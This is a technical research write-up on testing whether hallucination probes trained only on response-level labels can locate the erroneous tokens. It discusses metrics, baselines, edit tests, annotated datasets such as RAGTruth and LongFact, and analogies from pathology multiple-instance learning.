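Training and tuning should both use only response labels. Using span labels to choose the layer, the temperature or the stopping point gives the training process information about locations, so the result is for a probe with a little span supervision.

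The comparison should also be limited to tokens within positive responses. Suppose a probe gives every token of a positive response a logit of 2 and every token of a negative response a logit of −2, so it cannot locate the offending tokens. With a witness rate of 5% and equally many tokens from positive and negative responses, its token-level AUROC over the whole test set is still 0.76, because the offending tokens score higher than every token in the negative responses. Within each positive response, its AUROC is 0.5.

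Suitable metrics are the AUROC within each positive response, the hit rate and average precision. The hit rate is the share of positive responses whose top-scoring token lies in a marked span, and average precision is high when offending tokens rank near the top. Under a random ranking, both roughly equal the witness rate. If each response has one wrong token, a hit rate of 12% is therefore no better than chance on eight-token answers but nearly 50 times chance on 400-token biographies.

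Chance is easy to beat, so the test needs stronger baselines. In answers of the form "She was born in Warsaw in 1871 .", a rule that always picks the second-to-last token finds every wrong year from position alone. If names and numbers make up a fifth of the tokens and contain all the errors, a rule that picks one of them at random has five times the hit rate of chance. The language model's own token probabilities are another baseline that needs no training, and a probe is useful only if it beats them.

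A probe with the same design and layer, trained on span labels, serves as an upper reference. If it reaches a hit rate of 60% and the response-trained probe reaches 30%, the hidden states contain information that training on response labels did not extract. If both reach 30%, better response labels won't help much.

Annotators disagree about where errors begin and end, so even a perfect probe would not match every annotation. Counting separately how often the top score falls just after the marked span, or on the full stop of the same sentence, helps distinguish a probe that reacts to the end of a faulty sentence from one that scores at random. Because the tokens of one response depend on one another, error bars should come from resampling whole responses.

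### Correcting the error and scoring again

An edit test shows which token a high score depends on. The test replaces "1871" with "1867" in the Curie response, runs the language model over the corrected text and scores every token again. The table shows the results for four hypothetical probes, each of which gives a logit of 3 to one token of the wrong answer and −3 to the rest.

| What the probe reacts to | Top token in the wrong answer | Score on the year, before and after | Highest score, before and after |
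|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong year | 1871 | 3, −3 | 3, −3 |
| The end of a sentence with an error | full stop | −3, −3 | 3, −3 |
| Doubt about the year to come | second "in" | −3, −3 | 3, 3 |
| The word "Warsaw" | Warsaw | −3, −3 | 3, 3 |

After the correction, the highest score drops both for the probe that reacts to the year and for the one that reacts to the end of the sentence. A lower response score is therefore evidence of localization only if the drop occurs on the edited token. The score on the second "in" can't change, because that token's hidden state depends only on the text before the edit.

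The test needs a control that replaces 1871 with another wrong year, such as 1873. The score should stay high. If it drops, the probe has probably learned something about the token "1871" itself.

Correcting the year also helps show whether a probe tracks error or surprise. Suppose the language model gave the wrong year, "1871", a probability of 0.4 and the correct year, "1867", a probability of 0.3. The negative log-probability, a common measure of surprise, is 0.92 for the wrong year and 1.20 for the correct one, so a probe that tracks surprise would score the correct year as more likely to be an error.

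A probe may fail the edit test and still be useful. If it detects that the model was guessing, it may flag the year in both versions, because the guess was equally uncertain. It could still locate the right token in most natural errors. The test also works less well when later sentences build on the error. If a biography later gives an age that fits 1871, correcting the birth year makes the two contradict each other, and a high score on the age would be justified.

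### Annotated responses to test on

RAGTruth suits the test well because its response labels follow from its hand-marked spans, so a probe can be trained on the response labels in one part of the corpus and tested against the spans in another. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 899 RAGTruth test responses, 411 of them hallucinated, and computed token probabilities with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. A probe could read the hidden states of the same models.

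Obeso and colleagues describe HalluEntity as a set of 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, with the hallucinated entities marked. It is too small for training, and because GPT-3.5's weights aren't public, the hidden states would have to come from another model reading the finished text.

Obeso and colleagues' LongFact annotations cover far more text but come from a language model, which wrongly flagged 15.8% of correct entities in an audit. If such mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 entities and no errors has a 97% chance of at least one false flag. Response labels derived from these spans would be positive for almost every long answer, leaving few negative bags. Treating each sentence as a bag would reduce the problem.

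The original evaluations of the response-trained hallucination probes described earlier did not measure localization against span annotations. Jia and colleagues came closest by measuring how well their model finds the first wrong step of a solution, but a step is much larger than a token. The remaining evidence comes from related settings and from two reference points on language models: token probabilities, which need no training, and probes trained on span labels.

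### Sentence labels and slide labels

In 2018, Marek Rei and Anders Søgaard trained a network with soft attention to classify sentences, then compared its attention weights with token annotations on four datasets. The weights matched the annotations better than gradient-based scores did, and sometimes came close to a network trained on token labels. In 2021, Kamil Bujel, Helen Yannakoudakis and Rei found that soft attention methods did poorly on transformers, where self-attention spreads information about the sentence over many tokens, though making the attention weights sharper helped. Hidden states in a large language model also spread information over tokens, so the later result is probably the better guide for a token probe.

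In pathology, the same images have both bag-level and instance-level labels. Each bag is a scanned tissue slide, and its instances are small patches, often thousands of them. In *SGPMIL*, Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2025) agree with Castro-Macías and colleagues that researchers rarely measure how well attention identifies the relevant patches. Their method learns a probability distribution over each patch's attention score instead of a single number. They report better patch-level results while maintaining slide-level performance.

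Castro-Macías and colleagues measured slide-level and patch-level performance for ten methods trained only on slide labels. The table shows AUROC on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node slides for detecting breast cancer that has spread. The patch scores are mostly attention values. SmAP and SmTAP are the paper's own methods, and ABMIL is the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues.

| Method | Transformer over the patches | Slides | Patches |
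|---|---|---|---|
| CAMIL | yes | 0.984 | 0.742 |
| DFTD-MIL | no | 0.983 | 0.884 |
| SmAP | no | 0.976 | 0.960 |
| SmTAP | yes | 0.976 | 0.789 |
| TransMIL | yes | 0.973 | 0.781 |
| CLAM | no | 0.960 | 0.849 |
| ABMIL | no | 0.956 | 0.819 |
| DSMIL | no | 0.947 | 0.760 |
| GTP | yes | 0.748 | 0.442 |
| SETMIL | yes | 0.715 | 0.615 |

CAMIL classifies slides best but ranks eighth of ten on patches. The eight methods that classify slides well score within 0.04 of one another on slides, but their patch AUROC ranges from 0.74 to 0.96. GTP ranks patches worse than chance and still reaches 0.75 on slides. Small differences in patch AUROC mean little, though, because what appears to be the same SmTAP model scores 0.789 here and 0.841 in a separate comparison of design variants.

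In histograms of attention values, TransMIL and GTP give low attention to both healthy and diseased patches. CAMIL gives high attention to diseased patches, but it also gives healthy ones medium to high attention. CLAM and DSMIL give healthy patches low attention, but their values for diseased patches vary widely. A ranking metric such as AUROC isn't enough for someone who needs a yes-or-no label on each patch. TransMIL's patch AUROC is 0.781, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, is only 0.127, compared with 0.840 for SmAP.

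SmAP is attention pooling with one added step. Before pooling, it repeatedly mixes each patch's vector with those of its neighbours while holding it close to its original value:

$$G^{(t)} = \alpha\,(I - L)\,G^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,U.$$

Here $U$ holds the original vectors, $L$ is a matrix built from the map of which patches touch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Ten rounds are enough. This step raised patch AUROC on CAMELYON16 from 0.819 to 0.960 and on prostate slides from 0.768 to 0.799. On brain scans, where each instance is a whole slice, it lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.806 to 0.798. On CAMELYON16, weaker smoothing located cancer better and stronger smoothing classified slides better, so tuning $\alpha$ on slide labels would give worse localization.

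The gap between classifying bags and locating the instances responsible should also appear with tokens, because the loss in both settings depends only on the bag-level prediction. Its size may differ, though. A method such as ABMIL encodes each patch from its own pixels, so the features of healthy tissue can't contain information about a tumour elsewhere on the slide, whereas the hidden state of a full stop can contain information about a wrong year earlier in the response. Smoothing over neighbours also suits text less well, since an error may occupy a single token.

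The transformer methods are the closer analogy to hidden states because they let every patch influence the others. On CAMELYON16, the three that classify slides well have patch AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the five methods without a transformer. I would not put much weight on this difference as a warning for token probes, because the two groups overlap almost completely on the prostate slides.

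### What token probabilities locate on RAGTruth

Qiao and colleagues propose a detector that needs no training, only the probabilities the language model gave to its own tokens. It first averages the token probabilities within each word. With $q_k$ as the average for word $k$, the risk score of a response is

$$R = -\log\Big(\min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}\Big),$$

which picks out the least confident pair of neighbouring words. If the word before "1871" has a probability of 0.9 and "1871" has 0.1, the pair averages 0.5 and the risk is 0.69. The lowest single word would give a risk of 2.30. Averaging over a pair means that one rare but correct word can't dominate the score by itself.

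The table compares this rule with three simpler ones. The short-answer column averages results over four models and four question-answering datasets, where an answer counts as correct if its meaning is close to that of a reference answer. The last two columns cover only the 411 hallucinated RAGTruth responses.

| Lowest probability of | Response AUROC, short answers | Response AUROC, RAGTruth | Top choice overlaps a marked span | Average precision on tokens |
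|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.752 | 0.428 | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| Two neighbouring tokens | 0.775 | 0.568 | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| One word | 0.807 | 0.375 | 4.7% | 15.4% |
| Two neighbouring words | 0.799 | 0.587 | 14.3% | 17.3% |

The least likely token falls inside a marked span in about 4 of the 411 responses. Such tokens probably occur where the model had several good ways to phrase something. In one response with an invented recipe, the least confident pair of words was "Based on", a stock opening. The word-pair rule does much better, partly because a pair of words covers more text than one token and so overlaps a span more easily.

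Average precision varies much less, from 14% to 17%, and how good these scores are depends on the share of tokens the annotators marked. A random ranking would score about that share, so the word-pair rule would score nearly three times chance if they marked 6% of the tokens, but barely above chance if they marked 15%.

Scoring by the single least likely word gives the highest AUROC on short answers and the lowest on RAGTruth, where it is well below 0.5. Qiao and colleagues explain that longer responses contain more words, so a single low probability can dominate the score. Taking the maximum over probe scores has the same weakness. Good response-level results on short answers are therefore weak evidence that a method can locate errors in long ones.

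One RAGTruth response states that "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", while the source passages describe India opposing American involvement. The word-pair rule selects "opposed Indian", which lies inside the marked span, and ranks the response at the 99.9th percentile of risk. Perplexity, which averages over the whole response, ranks it at the 39.5th. The invented recipe includes baking hard-boiled eggs at 300 °F for 15 to 20 minutes, although the source passages give no oven instructions. The model wrote this with confidence, and the word-pair rule ranks the response near the first percentile. A trained probe would have to catch confident errors like this one to improve on the rule.

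A hidden state could in principle encode that the recipe has no support in the source, even when the token probabilities are high. It is not yet known whether a probe trained on response labels would detect this, or on which token. The probe would have to beat an average precision of 17.3% on these 411 responses.

### Entity labels from a model with web search

By contrast, Obeso and colleagues collected labels that mark where the errors are. To the 2,280 LongFact prompts they added about ten times as many new ones, which ask about specialised topics, famous people, research with citations and landmark court cases. Several open models wrote the answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted each name, date, number or citation from an answer and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and Obeso and colleagues count the last two as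 hallucinated.

The annotator sometimes invented spans that weren't in the answer, so software discards any span that doesn't match the text word for word. This check can't catch a wrong label on a real span.

To audit their labels, Obeso and colleagues had a human annotator check 50 entities, and the annotator agreed with the labels on 84%. For a larger check, they had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation and insert 904 known errors into 100 texts. The labeling pipeline caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labeled every inserted error that it extracted as a span, so all 175 misses were errors it failed to extract.

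False flags affect evaluation as well as training. If 20% of the extracted entities are really hallucinated and the audit's rates apply, then 39% of the entities labelled hallucinated are correct. A probe that perfectly separated true from false entities, and scored all true entities alike, would reach an AUROC of only 0.81 against these labels. Measured AUROCs are higher, perhaps because real answers contain a larger share of hallucinations or because the pipeline makes fewer false flags on them than in the audit. The probes may also have partly learned which facts are hard for the annotator to verify, and these may often be obscure facts that the language model is also unsure of.

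The training loss combines a term for every token with a term for every span:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} c_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big).$$

Each token inside span $s$ gets the span's label $y_s$ as its own label $y_i$, and tokens outside all spans get the label 0. The weight $c_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for the rest, which keeps the many ordinary tokens from dominating. The low weight outside spans also limits the damage from errors the annotator missed, whose tokens are wrongly labeled 0. During training $\omega$ is annealed from 0 to 1, as in the first Constitutional Classifiers.

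Obeso and colleagues give the example "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong. Taking the maximum lets the probe single out that token. By the end of training, however, tokens outside the annotated spans receive no direct gradient, and their scores stay low only because of the earlier training phase and the shared weights.

The table shows AUROC on the annotated entities in LongFact answers. The last column is for probes with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to the language model's layers. These are not probes in the usual sense, because the language model is no longer frozen.

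| Model | Token perplexity | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.706 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 0.820 | 0.873 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | – | 0.838 | 0.895 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | – | 0.848 | 0.889 |

The last three models had only 2,000 annotated answers each for training, compared with about 25,000 for the two Llama models. On medical questions, which the training data did not include, the linear probes still scored 0.856 and 0.873, while perplexity fell to about 0.65. Performance was similar across dates, people, organisations and other common entity types.

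The linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B detects 59% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them hallucinated, it would flag about 12 hallucinated entities and 8 supported ones.

These figures measure less than the test described above, because the spans are given in advance and the probe is not tested on other tokens, such as full stops or ordinary verbs. Entities from different answers are also ranked together, so part of the AUROC may come from recognising answers to hard questions. Even so, the results are a useful baseline for Llama-3.1-8B. On the same answers, a response-trained linear probe should score above 0.76 to be worth using, and at 0.85 it would be nearly as good as training on span labels.

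### Short answers as a substitute for long annotations

For short trivia questions, a response label comes close to being a span label. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each TriviaQA question, kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time or wrongly every time, and put the resulting label on the one entity given as the answer. A developer can produce such labels from a grader's verdict and a rule that finds the answer in the text, without searching for evidence.

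On LongFact, linear probes trained on these short answers scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. If the long-trained probes in this experiment scored about 0.85, as in the table, the short-trained ones scored roughly 0.75, no better than token perplexity. On TriviaQA, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of those trained on short answers.

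The labels used to train the probes on short answers identified the exact entity each referred to, so ambiguity about location can't explain why those probes did worse. A more likely cause is the content of the training data. A trivia answer rarely puts a wrong fact beside a correct one, and the filtering removed every question that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, leaving only clear cases. HaMI and most of Fujikawa and Sato's experiments also used short answers for training, with even less information about location, so their probes may well transfer to long text no better.

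Other methods also score higher on short answers than on long ones. Obeso and colleagues asked the models directly whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination, which gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out its predictions are, scored higher than the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.938 against 0.918) but well below it on LongFact (0.742 against 0.854). A test of localization on short answers alone could therefore make an untrained baseline look as good as a probe.

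### A phrase is a smaller bag

A span label removes most, but not all, of the ambiguity in a response label. Under response labels, the scorer that fires on a wrong year and the one that fires on the full stop after it have the same loss. If an annotator marks "1871" as the span, the maximum score inside the span is 3 for the year scorer and −3 for the stop scorer. Their losses on that span are 0.05 and 3.05, so training now favors the year scorer.

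The span is still a bag with one label. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the extended LongFact prompts, the median annotated span has 5 tokens, so the offending tokens could be any of 31 combinations. When the span's score is the maximum over its tokens, a probe that fires on "born" in every false "born in 2002" has the same loss as one that fires on "02". This makes no difference if the probe is only used to flag the phrase, but it matters to someone who wants to highlight or replace only the wrong digits.

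Longer spans bring back more of the original problem, because the label doesn't identify which tokens are wrong. About a tenth of spans have 13 tokens or more. Many of these long spans occur because the error lies in a relation between real things. One is "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Jackson and the Senate both exist, but the claim could be false because the Senate did ratify the treaty, because it refused for another reason or because a different senator led the opposition. In each case the label covers the whole clause, and a high score on any one token satisfies the loss. To find out which part the probe responds to, one would have to correct the verb, the reason and the name separately and score the clause after each change.
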